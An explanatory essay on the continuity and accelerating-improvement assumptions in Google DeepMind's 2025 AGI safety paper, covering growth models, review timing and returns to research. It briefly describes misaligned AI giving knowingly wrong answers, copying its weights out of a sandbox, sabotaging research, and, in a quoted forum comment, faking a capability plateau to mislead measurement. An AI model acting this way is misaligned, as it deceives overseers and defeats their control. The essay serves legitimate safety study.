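# Google DeepMind's Assumptions of Approximate Continuity and Accelerating AI Improvement

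## The 2025 paper and the assumptions it plans on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and several rivals are trying to build it. In April 2025 the laboratory published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues on how it hopes to keep such systems from doing severe harm. Two of the paper's planning assumptions seem at first to conflict. The paper assumes that AI capabilities rise smoothly with the resources and effort put into them. It also assumes that AI might speed up its own development so much that progress would look sudden in calendar time.

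The paper has thirty authors, including Rohin Shah, who is listed first, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. It came out on 2 April and runs to 145 pages, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Most of it concerns misuse, where a person instructs an AI system to do harm that its developer did not intend, and misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly does harm against the developer's intent. A misaligned system might, for instance, give a confident answer that it knows to be wrong but that its overseers cannot fault.

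Shah and colleagues leave out plain mistakes, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it did not know the line needed repair. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle those. They also leave out structural risks, which arise between many people, organisations and AI systems and which a single developer can rarely fix. They do not cover governance either, although they call it "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

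The paper describes itself as a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution", with many problems still open. The company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), presents it as a starting point for discussion with the rest of the industry. In episode 45 of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) suggested to Samuel Albanie, a co-author who worked mostly on the assumptions section, that little in the paper would surprise people in the field. Albanie replied that the team had been relying on some of the assumptions without spelling them out. Writing them down forced the team to ask what the evidence was and what would make them drop an assumption. He singled out continuity as having some complexity.

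### Why the authors do not wait for incidents

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases a technology in stages, watches for trouble through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, and tightens its safeguards where it finds any. Acting earlier can backfire, because unnecessary rules still have drawbacks. They point to airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits and did not make flying more dangerous.

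That strategy fails when the first incident could be a catastrophe. The paper defines severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, while an event that permanently destroys humanity is clearly above it. The paper compares the problem to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule that out by calculation because a test could itself have caused the catastrophe.

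Developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. But precautions based on weak evidence are more likely to be useless or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term from Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report.

They handle this by asking, for each risk, whether anyone can yet see how the dangerous capability would come about. If so, they propose research and safeguards now. If not, they defer work on the risk until there is more evidence, which might show that the worry was unfounded or what kind of safeguard would work.

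Postponing work on a risk is only sensible if the warning arrives before the harm does, so much of the plan depends on how AI progresses. Google DeepMind expects to see the postponed risks coming because capabilities do not usually leap ahead while resources grow steadily. The plan also requires safety research to speed up along with everything else.

### The five assumptions

The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

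1. The current paradigm continues. Developers will go on building the most advanced AI through learning and search, with more computation, more data and better algorithms.
2. There is no human ceiling. AI capabilities will not stop rising when they match those of the most capable people.
3. Timelines are uncertain. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, and arrival by 2030 is plausible.
4. Improvement may accelerate. AI that automates research could plausibly set off a feedback loop of ever faster progress.
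5. Capabilities are approximately continuous. They will not jump by large amounts while the inputs to AI research grow gradually.

The assumption about the paradigm is loose. Albanie told Filan that it would still hold if something replaced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, but not if the field switched to uploading human brains. Shah and colleagues argue for it only for the five years to 2030. They say that if progress within the paradigm stalls, much of their research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. If another paradigm takes over, many of their plans would no longer fit and they would have to rethink their approach from the ground up.

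In chess, AI capability has not stopped at the human level. The best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A person cannot reliably judge the moves of a player that much stronger. Google DeepMind therefore plans to use amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the outputs of AI systems more capable than those people.

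The timeline forecasts cited in the 2025 paper disagree widely, but their dates have tended to move closer. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Clark (2025), in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 407*, found the paper's mention of 2030 notable coming from a "typically quite understated organization".

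Because of this uncertainty, the paper favors an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that a developer can put in place quickly if powerful AI arrives soon. In practice, these are methods that fit into the way companies already train and run their models. The paper still describes slower research as worth funding, for example formal methods or agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act), but leaves it out of the plan because it may not be ready in time.

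### Acceleration and continuity

Both of the remaining assumptions depend on the difference between the inputs to AI research and the calendar time it takes. The inputs are computation, data and research effort. Research effort is the amount of skilled work that goes into improving AI, whether people or AI systems do it, just as ploughing is an input to farming whether a horse or a tractor pulls the plough. A farmer who brings in ten tractors may finish in two days a job that used to take a month, but the harvest still depends on land, seed and ploughing as it did before.

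The acceleration assumption of Shah and colleagues is that the use of AI systems "could plausibly lead to a phase of accelerating growth". AI systems would take over part of the research, which would produce more AI systems and more efficient ones, and those would do more research. Shah and colleagues claim that this is likely enough to plan for, though they do not predict that it will happen. They also claim that in such a period people would have very little calendar time to notice a problem and respond.

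The continuity assumption is that general AI capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It sets no limit on speed in calendar time, so it is compatible with the paper's assumption about accelerating improvement. If capabilities shot upwards relative to the inputs, that would count as a jump, even if the curve had no visible break.

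The word "approximate" leaves room for sudden improvements if they are not too large, are rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and stay within a narrow skill. Size matters because the harms considered in the paper require a model to carry out complex plans reliably, so the dangerous case is a model that gains this ability in one step. Narrowness matters because real tasks draw on many skills at once, and a model that suddenly excels at one will probably still get stuck on the others.

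The paper gives no figure for general capability for any of these limits. Its closest figure is for single tasks, where a jump from chance-level accuracy to above 90% in one round of scaling would be a concern. Without a figure for general capability, two people could look at the same model release and disagree about whether the assumption had failed.

Google DeepMind's plan depends on approximate continuity, while accelerating improvement is only a possibility the plan is meant to cover. If the feedback loop behind acceleration never starts, Google DeepMind will have prepared for something that didn't happen, and the rest of the plan will stand. If continuity fails, risks that Google DeepMind chose to postpone could arrive before any research has been done on them.

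### What continuity allows

Assuming continuity, Shah and colleagues can test their approach step by step. Each generation of models is a modest advance on the last, so a flaw in the reasoning behind the approach that only appears at higher capability should appear while the models are still manageable. They can also build defences before they are needed. If a company can see roughly when its models will become good at attacking computer systems, it can improve its detection of misuse beforehand. It can also strengthen the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, before any model can copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company's computers.

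Continuity also makes Google DeepMind's task much easier. Its approach does not have to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI, only to the capabilities that could plausibly arise "during the next several scales", and it leaves anything beyond that for later. If AI instead jumped in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, the researchers write that they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

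The paper is clear that approximate continuity does not remove the need for foresight. It only justifies extrapolating from trends, which requires knowing what present models can do. For this the company relies partly on releasing models to the public, since users will probably find capabilities it has missed. That seems risky where the potential harms are severe, because a user could reveal a capability by causing the harm, and outside users cannot test a model that the company runs only internally. The paper does acknowledge that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, and that with no predictability at all, adequate protection would become too expensive.

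### What the plan covers and what it puts off

Shah and colleagues use "Exceptional AGI" as a reference point. It is the fourth level of a scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, where it was called "Virtuoso AGI". A system at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Filan objected that this sounds easy, since anyone who learns the basics of juggling is already better at it than 99% of people. Albanie answered that the comparison is only with adults who have the skill, which for juggling he would take to mean people who can keep perhaps three balls in the air. Shah and colleagues offer the level as an illustration and do not claim that danger begins there, because different harms need different capabilities.

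The plan covers chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents that use tools. It also covers AI systems with some concepts or abilities that people cannot easily understand, as long as the gap with humans is moderate. The authors think amplified oversight can work across a moderate gap even if it would fail with a superintelligence.

The paper partly covers recursive improvement, in which AI systems do AI research that yields better AI systems. For the foreseeable future, the authors expect this to happen through AI systems doing the kinds of research that human researchers do. They cite RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, as a way to measure that ability. If an AI system sabotaged such research, they would treat it like any other case of misalignment. The plan does not cover systems that edit their own weights, because the authors do not expect them soon.

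This boundary limits the method of improvement but not its speed or results. The paper concedes that a loop made entirely of familiar research could still produce new capabilities that its approach does not address, and do so before anyone has developed safeguards. It proposes applying AI to safety research as well, but leaves the details to future work because they depend on what AI systems can do at the time.

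Shah and colleagues also put off dealing with goal drift, the possibility that a system reasoning at length during a task might revise its basic concepts and that its goals might shift too, undoing what its training had achieved. They judged that models were far from being able to revise their concepts this way. They noted that current designs give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning in exchange for faster training. They also cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test the ability to learn new skills and are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

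Leading models have since reached high scores on the original version of those puzzles. Solving short puzzles requires far less than rebuilding one's concepts mid-task, so the scores do not by themselves show that goal drift is a present danger. But they weaken one reason for postponing the subject, and Google DeepMind had advised developers to keep monitoring this ability. The plan included a related problem from the start, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in unfamiliar conditions turns out to pursue a different goal from the one its developers thought it had learned.

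Superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, is the largest topic the paper postpones. Google DeepMind expects that it would bring capabilities nobody has yet thought to prepare for, and that automated researchers may have made human ones obsolete before it arrives. In that case, much of the safety work would depend on bootstrapping, in which an already aligned AI system helps align its more capable successor.

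## How progress can be smooth in inputs and sudden in time

Long before anyone builds a superintelligence, AI systems may be able to do machine-learning research as well as human experts. In section 3.5 of the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues treat this as a threshold of its own, because such systems could start the loop of recursive improvement. If the loop starts, they see "a significant chance" of a large jump in calendar time. They still think that continuity would survive, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

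1. General capability rises smoothly with computation, data and research effort.
2. Work by AI systems counts as research effort, just as work by people does.
3. Once AI systems can do expert research, a company can put a great many of them to work, and research effort surges.
4. Capability surges too, but it stays on the same curve relative to research effort.

The third step is plausible because software is easy to copy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, as long as there was computing power to run them.

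The speed of progress in calendar time depends on how much capability each unit of input adds and how many units developers use each month. The continuity assumption limits only how much each unit adds. A company that put in twenty times as much research effort per month could progress far faster without violating it.

Others had made much the same point before Google DeepMind. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point, though nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, whose *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* considers how long it might take to get from AI that could do 20% of human work to AI that could do all of it. Even with no discontinuities, he gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than a year. The forum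 post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to calling smooth progress slow, and its author weakly expects smooth progress to be faster in calendar time than discontinuous progress.

An earlier post, *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), uses image generation as an example. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, a type of neural network, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 their pictures were nearly photorealistic, although each paper had improved only slightly on the last. The post also argues that recursive improvement is compatible with continuity, because people would have a nearly ultraintelligent machine before an ultraintelligent one.

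The post's definition of continuity, however, requires that no single project suddenly produce an AI far more competent than anyone else's. Under Google DeepMind's definition, one company could leave all its rivals behind within weeks without violating continuity, provided it had put in enough automated research to account for its lead.

An economic model of an AI company by Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, puts the argument in mathematical form. The pace of progress in the model is

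dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where F is capability, K is the company's computing power, and x is the share of that power that goes to capability research. The exponent ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pace responds to computing power. If ε is one half, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. The factor φ(F) captures recursive improvement, since a more capable model does research faster. In Gan's baseline, research at the end of the period is ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power.

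After dividing both sides by φ(F) and summing over time, the left side depends only on the capability reached. The right side is the research capacity the company has accumulated, which Gan treats as a clock. A given amount of accumulated capacity always brings the company to the same capability, whether that takes two years or two months.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each doubling of research input adds 10 points of capability. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before.

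| Doubling | Length in months | Starts after month | Capability gained by its end | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Second | 8.4 | 12.0 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Third | 5.9 | 20.4 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 26.3 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Fifth | 2.9 | 30.4 | 50 | 3.5 |

Capability in this example rises in a straight line when plotted against doublings of research input, but curves upwards until it is almost vertical when plotted against months. The first 50 points take about 33 months and the next 50 take less than six.

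The doublings never take more than 40 months in total, however many there are, because their lengths form a geometric series whose sum is 12 divided by 0.3. A real company would run short of chips, electricity or data at some point, so the 40 months comes from the arithmetic and is not a forecast. The example also assumes that the loop keeps getting stronger, which growth models leave open.

Now suppose the company's safety review always takes three months. During the first doubling, the company can finish a review with nine months to spare, and its models gain only two or three points during the review. During the fourth, it can still finish with about five weeks to spare. The fifth doubling starts after about 30 months and lasts only 2.9 months, which is too short for a review.

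After that the review falls behind quickly. If a review starts with the sixth doubling, the company's models will be about 17 points more capable by the time the review ends. A review that starts after month 37 will not finish before the 40 months are up. Cutting the review to one month delays the problem by only a little over six months, until the eighth doubling, which is too short for even a one-month review. Reviews that kept getting faster could do better.

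### Which jumps the assumption allows

In footnote 9 of the paper, Shah and colleagues count a steep enough rise relative to inputs as a jump, because they reason that sufficiently drastic acceleration would have similar implications. Without this rule, continuity would be too easy to defend, since even a very steep rise would count as continuous.

In the example, each doubling takes less time than the last, but this doesn't count as a jump, because each one still adds 10 points. If the fifth doubling added 60 points, that would be a jump, even if capability passed through every value on the way up.

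The continuity assumption also allows real jumps, within limits on their size, frequency and generality. The paper describes all three limits in terms of what the company could cope with, so they depend on calendar time more than the definition of continuity suggests.

A jump is too large if a model goes from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Reliability at each step matters a lot for complex plans. If a plan has 20 steps and a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it will complete the whole plan about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about one time in eight.

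But the size of a jump also depends on how often somebody tests the models. In the worked example, a company that tests its newest model every three months would see gains of two or three points at the start and about 16 points between months 33 and 36, even though the curve relative to research input is just as smooth as before.

Surprises can also become more frequent in time without becoming more frequent relative to inputs. Shah and colleagues accept occasional surprises because a company can mount an emergency effort to deal with each one, although they call this expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy. Such an effort takes up people's time. If the example had one surprise at the end of every second doubling, the surprises would come at about months 20, 30, 35 and 38. The company would have ten months to recover from the first but under three to recover from the third.

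Generality is limited when only one of a model's skills suddenly improves, because its other skills hold it back. Automated research could weaken this limit, because the extra research effort can go into many capabilities at once, including whichever one is holding the model back. Each gain might be on trend relative to inputs, but people outside the company would see its models get better at nearly everything within a few weeks.

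### Testing takes calendar time

The argument is mathematically valid. If capability is a smooth function of inputs and inputs surge, capability can jump in calendar time without jumping relative to inputs. However, Google DeepMind wants continuity so that it can test its safeguards step by step, and testing takes time. Somebody has to run the experiment, interpret the result, and build and check a better safeguard.

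If a company automated all its capability research but left safety to the same staff as before, progress would overwhelm the staff even if capabilities still increased smoothly with inputs.

So the plan must also assume that safety effort grows along with the other inputs. Shah and colleagues expect to foresee the risks they have postponed "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel". In section 3.5, they say that safety planning and monitoring will likely need significant help from AI. With that help, a sudden leap would look closer to the trend when measured against "the amount of cognitive labor spent in analyzing and preparing for it".

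That last phrase is about the effort that goes into making models safe, while the continuity assumption is about a different input, the research effort that makes them more capable. The two grow together only if companies make sure they do. The paper's list of five assumptions doesn't include the premise that companies will do this, though the plan seems to need it as much as anything on the list.

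Gan's model shows what happens without it. In the model, safety knowledge is a separate stock that builds up at a rate that depends on the share of computing power given to safety research, not the amount. At a fixed share, growth in computing power speeds up capability research but not safety research. Slowing capability research then lowers the danger, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives. This is an assumption of Gan's, not a finding, but it is roughly the opposite of what Google DeepMind's plan requires.

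Slower progress also has a downside in the model. Each step up in capability adds some danger, however long the step takes. The rest of the danger builds up month by month while a dangerous model is in use, so slower progress means longer exposure at each level.

Some safety work is hard to speed up because people are supposed to do it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude can write it.

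Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line, and code from automated accounts received far fewer still. This suggests that people were reviewing code less closely, but a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting, and open-source projects may not work the way frontier laboratories do.

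Their proposed remedy, the comprehension audit, would take up more human time. The people responsible for a piece of research would explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues also mention other researchers' proposal to require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. The delay would slow down the loop, whereas Google DeepMind's plan would speed up the safety work.

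Governments and other institutions may be slower still. Chan and colleagues point out that it already takes years to understand and respond to the effects of a new technology, and that this may not speed up just because AI progress does. They acknowledge that rapid progress might also focus politicians' attention, and that AI forecasting tools could help institutions adapt.

Even noticing an acceleration takes time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), including Albanie and Shah, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. They also used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. Detection took two to three months with moderate noise, and could take several times longer with noisier data.

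The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. In the worked example, two to three months would take up most or all of the fifth doubling before anyone began a safety review. A company could probably do better with internal data, since it sees its own models before they appear on public benchmarks.

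Some benefits of continuity do not depend on how quickly new systems arrive. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that each new AI system would be only slightly better than its predecessors, including the ones people use to monitor it. That gap depends on how much capability each generation adds, so it could stay small even if generations were a week apart. But people would then have only a week to establish that the monitor was trustworthy.

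### Albanie's answer

Filan raised the calendar-time problem with Albanie in their AXRP interview, released in July 2025. He said that if he were following a step-by-step approach, he would run an experiment, think about the results for a while, and then work on a fix. He thought this process would be closely related to calendar time as long as a human was doing it, and he did not see how the approach could work if capabilities were smooth only relative to inputs.

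Albanie replied that it relies on "very careful measurement of the R&D capabilities of the models". If those capabilities are growing very fast, an increment of progress may take very little calendar time, but the company can still track it. The company would then have to reassess the risks and revise its plans at shorter and shorter intervals.

Filan wasn't satisfied, because people need time to think about a problem and design a fix. Albanie then described a continuous assessment of "safety buffers projected into the future". The company would look ahead to see how much further progress it could cover with the necessary tests, mitigations and checks. As progress sped up, the checks would come closer together in calendar time. If the company could not safely continue at that pace, "the system would have to stop".

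Filan described this in terms of doublings, and Albanie agreed. In his description, the company knows its current safeguards will work until research input has doubled. Once input has grown by a factor of 1.3, the company works out safeguards for the period after the doubling.

If input grows at a steady rate within each doubling, about 62% of the doubling is left at that point. In the worked example, this leaves about 3.7 months in the third doubling and 2.6 in the fourth. The three-month review therefore fails in the fourth doubling, one doubling earlier than if the company started it at the beginning of each doubling. Filan's own example was much faster, with milestones every three days and then every day and a half. Albanie accepted that, at such speeds, AI systems would have to do much of the safety work.

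Albanie said the company would stop if it lacked a suitable mitigation for the time available, or if it were not confident enough in its scheme of checks to continue, but not simply because the intervals had become shorter. He thought it highly plausible that progress would stall because nobody could make a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

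This addresses Filan's objection. If the company always waits for its review to finish, a fixed review time limits how fast it can progress. In the worked example, it could go no faster than one doubling every three months, and acceleration at that company would end around month 30. Step-by-step testing would work again because progress could no longer outpace the reviews.

This is hard to carry out because the company has to measure its models' research ability accurately while that ability is changing fast, and then actually stop. Albanie gave no figure in this exchange for the size of the safety buffer.

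The 2022 forum post *Continuity Assumptions* offers a similar solution, and the comments below it discuss its problems. The post distinguishes continuity in real time from continuity in learning time. It suggests that the jump from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, two of DeepMind's game-playing programs, looks much smaller when measured by learning effort than by date. It also argues that if important variables start changing more steeply, the people overseeing the system can notice and slow down or halt.

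One commenter asked whether continuity would matter in practice if an AI went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence within 24 hours. The post's author thought it would, because a developer with fast enough oversight could stop training partway. The commenter thought that even a year or two would be too short to solve the hard safety problems, and that competition would rule out a pause.

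Another commenter worried that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level until it was strong enough to stop pretending. This is a direct problem for Albanie's plan, which relies on measurements of systems that might have a reason to distort them. A third put the practical limit at the point where the change gets "inside your OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting through which people respond to events.

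Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much. They leave such governance questions out of their plan, so the stop that Albanie describes might protect people from Google DeepMind's models but not from other developers' models.

### Whether continuity could turn out to be false

The claim that progress is continuous relative to inputs can be tested only if the inputs can be measured. Computation and data can be counted, and headcount and salaries are rough but usable measures of human research effort. Automated research effort is harder to measure, because a better model does more useful research on the same chips.

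Suppose that a company's models gain 40 points in a month while its computing power and staff hardly change. This looks like a failure of continuity, but the gain would be on trend if the company's AI researchers had done four doublings' worth of work that month. If the only evidence for that work is the 40 points, then any acceleration relative to inputs could be attributed to more input in the same way, and footnote 9 would rule out nothing.

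A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* raises the same issue about the choice of axes. If someone plots AI power against computing power, the commenter writes, AI power can skyrocket once AI starts improving itself, even though computing power stays constant. In Gan's equation, recursive improvement makes capability accelerate relative to inputs if φ(F) counts as higher productivity, but capability stays on trend if φ(F) counts as more research effort. Shah and colleagues take the second option by counting automated research as an input. That is reasonable, but it means they need a way to measure automated research.

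The researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect AI progress to be abrupt in the ways that matter. According to another comment on the post, they agree that people will be able to draw some smooth curves afterwards, but doubt that anyone can identify those curves in advance or that those curves will be the ones with the most practical impact. The post's author replied that some curves will also show jumps, mostly in dimensions nobody cares about, and that the disagreement is over the dimensions that matter.

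The usual way of estimating algorithmic progress has a related weakness. Ho and colleagues use the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability and F is now the computation used to train it. k is how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Any rise in capability that computation does not explain therefore appears as an increase in b.

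By this method, the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain. Plausible values ranged from no fall at all to a fiftyfold fall, depending on which family of Meta's Llama models was used to set k.

This is a sensible way to estimate algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues do not present it as a test of continuity. But if someone used b as a stand-in for research effort, capability would match the inputs by construction. Their method for detecting accelerations does not test continuity either, because it looks for a change in the pace of progress over time, which the continuity assumption allows. Detecting an acceleration would be evidence that improvement was speeding up, but it would not show whether capability had also jumped relative to research effort.

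Chan and colleagues propose several measures that do not depend on how capable the resulting models are. Companies could report how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing power between activities, what share of their research spending goes to computation, and how their researchers spend their time. A large increase in the computing power used to run AI systems inside a company would be a sign that AI was doing more of the research.

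None of these measures shows how good the AI's work is. Chan and colleagues propose trials that could help, in which AI systems, people and mixed teams attempt the same research tasks. The results might give a rough conversion rate between an AI system's work and a person's, at least for tasks well defined enough to test this way. Another of their measures, the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance, doesn't help here because it is a result of research, and counting it as an input would bring back the circularity.

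More automation need not speed up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that companies will need more of it just to maintain the current pace. The most informative evidence would be internal productivity figures, logs of code changes and analyses of the research process, all of which belong to the laboratories. Outsiders therefore could not currently check a claim that a sudden gain was in line with the research that went into it.

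To test continuity fairly, a company would have to choose its measure of automated research before training a model, use it to forecast the model's general capability, and publish both the measure and the forecast. A result far above the forecast would count against the assumption. Google DeepMind needs forecasts like this anyway to build its defences in advance.

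## Growth models and surveys on whether the loop accelerates

In the worked example, each doubling took 30% less time than the last, but that result came only from invented numbers. A real loop could instead slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. More efficient AI allows more automated research, but progress accelerates only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty. Shah and colleagues base their assumption of acceleration on growth economics, past returns to software research, and surveys of AI researchers.

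### The growth equation

Their equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computation. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A.
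- I is the research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for instance because they duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, each further 1% of efficiency takes more effort than the one before.

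The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If research effort grows steadily by a few per cent a year, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computation, c. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so I = cA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

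The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β (r is above 1), the growth rate rises as the software improves. Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning A would reach infinity on a finite date. No real system could do that, so the model must break down before then. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β set to 1, an r of 0.83 makes each doubling about 12% longer than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the eleventh takes 39. An r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 13% shorter, and with the same 12-month start, all the doublings together would take less than eight years. The worked example, with its 30% cuts, corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

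Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. If efficiency has been doubling every 12 months and full automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight, then with β at 1 and r at 0.83, the next doubling takes less than two months. Five doublings fit into the first year, and progress returns to its old pace only after about 16 doublings. In this model, an r below 1 rules out runaway growth but not the shortage of calendar time that Google DeepMind wants to prepare for.

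### Estimates of the return to research

Erdil and colleagues had their best data on computer chess. They followed Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024 and converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into gains in efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform. Their best estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Since 1 is little more than one standard error above that estimate, it is unclear from these data whether a loop with these returns would speed up or slow down.

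Tests are also an imperfect stand-in for researchers, because they require more computing power than thought. The chess figure may therefore be a better estimate of the return on experiments than of the return on automated researchers.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, and combined this with a very broad prior guess about r.

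| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The estimates for the last four fields are medians, and the ranges are 90% intervals. Shah and colleagues report that all four medians are above 1, but none significantly. This is right for three, but the whole interval for SAT solvers is above 1.

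I wouldn't be right to lean on that exception, though.

Erdil and colleagues based their rate of progress for SAT solvers on another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They assumed that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. They call their conclusions for all four fields tentative because a different measure of research effort could change them.

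Returns in the wider economy look much lower. For US productivity from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25, although the data gave only weak evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all. For software, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default r of 1.25, based on the same estimates.

### Computation for experiments

Shah and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the growth model. Treating research as pure thought overstates growth, because AI researchers also need computation for experiments. The model also holds the stock of computation fixed, which understates growth because companies keep buying chips.

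*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. No one knows how far extra thought could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their results were inconclusive.

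The answer makes a large difference. If research effort depends equally on thought and experiments, doubling the number of automated researchers while computation stays fixed raises effort by only 41%. In that case, progress accelerates only if r is above 2, and the only median in the table that high is the one for SAT solvers.

Some algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster at the largest scales of training than at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until the company has enough computation. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms that the company couldn't benefit from until it had more chips.

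But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More capable AI can also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This wider loop could accelerate AI progress even where better algorithms alone could not, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower because it runs through the economy.

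### A calibration for frontier AI

Cunningham and colleagues extend Jones's equation to cases where people still do part of the research. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. Their condition for this "self-sustaining acceleration" is

r × s × k > 1

Here k is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms, and s is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI. In the fully automated model, s × k equals 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The condition then reduces to r > 1.

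They quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the scale Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. On these figures, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

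Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which is about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly an elevenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

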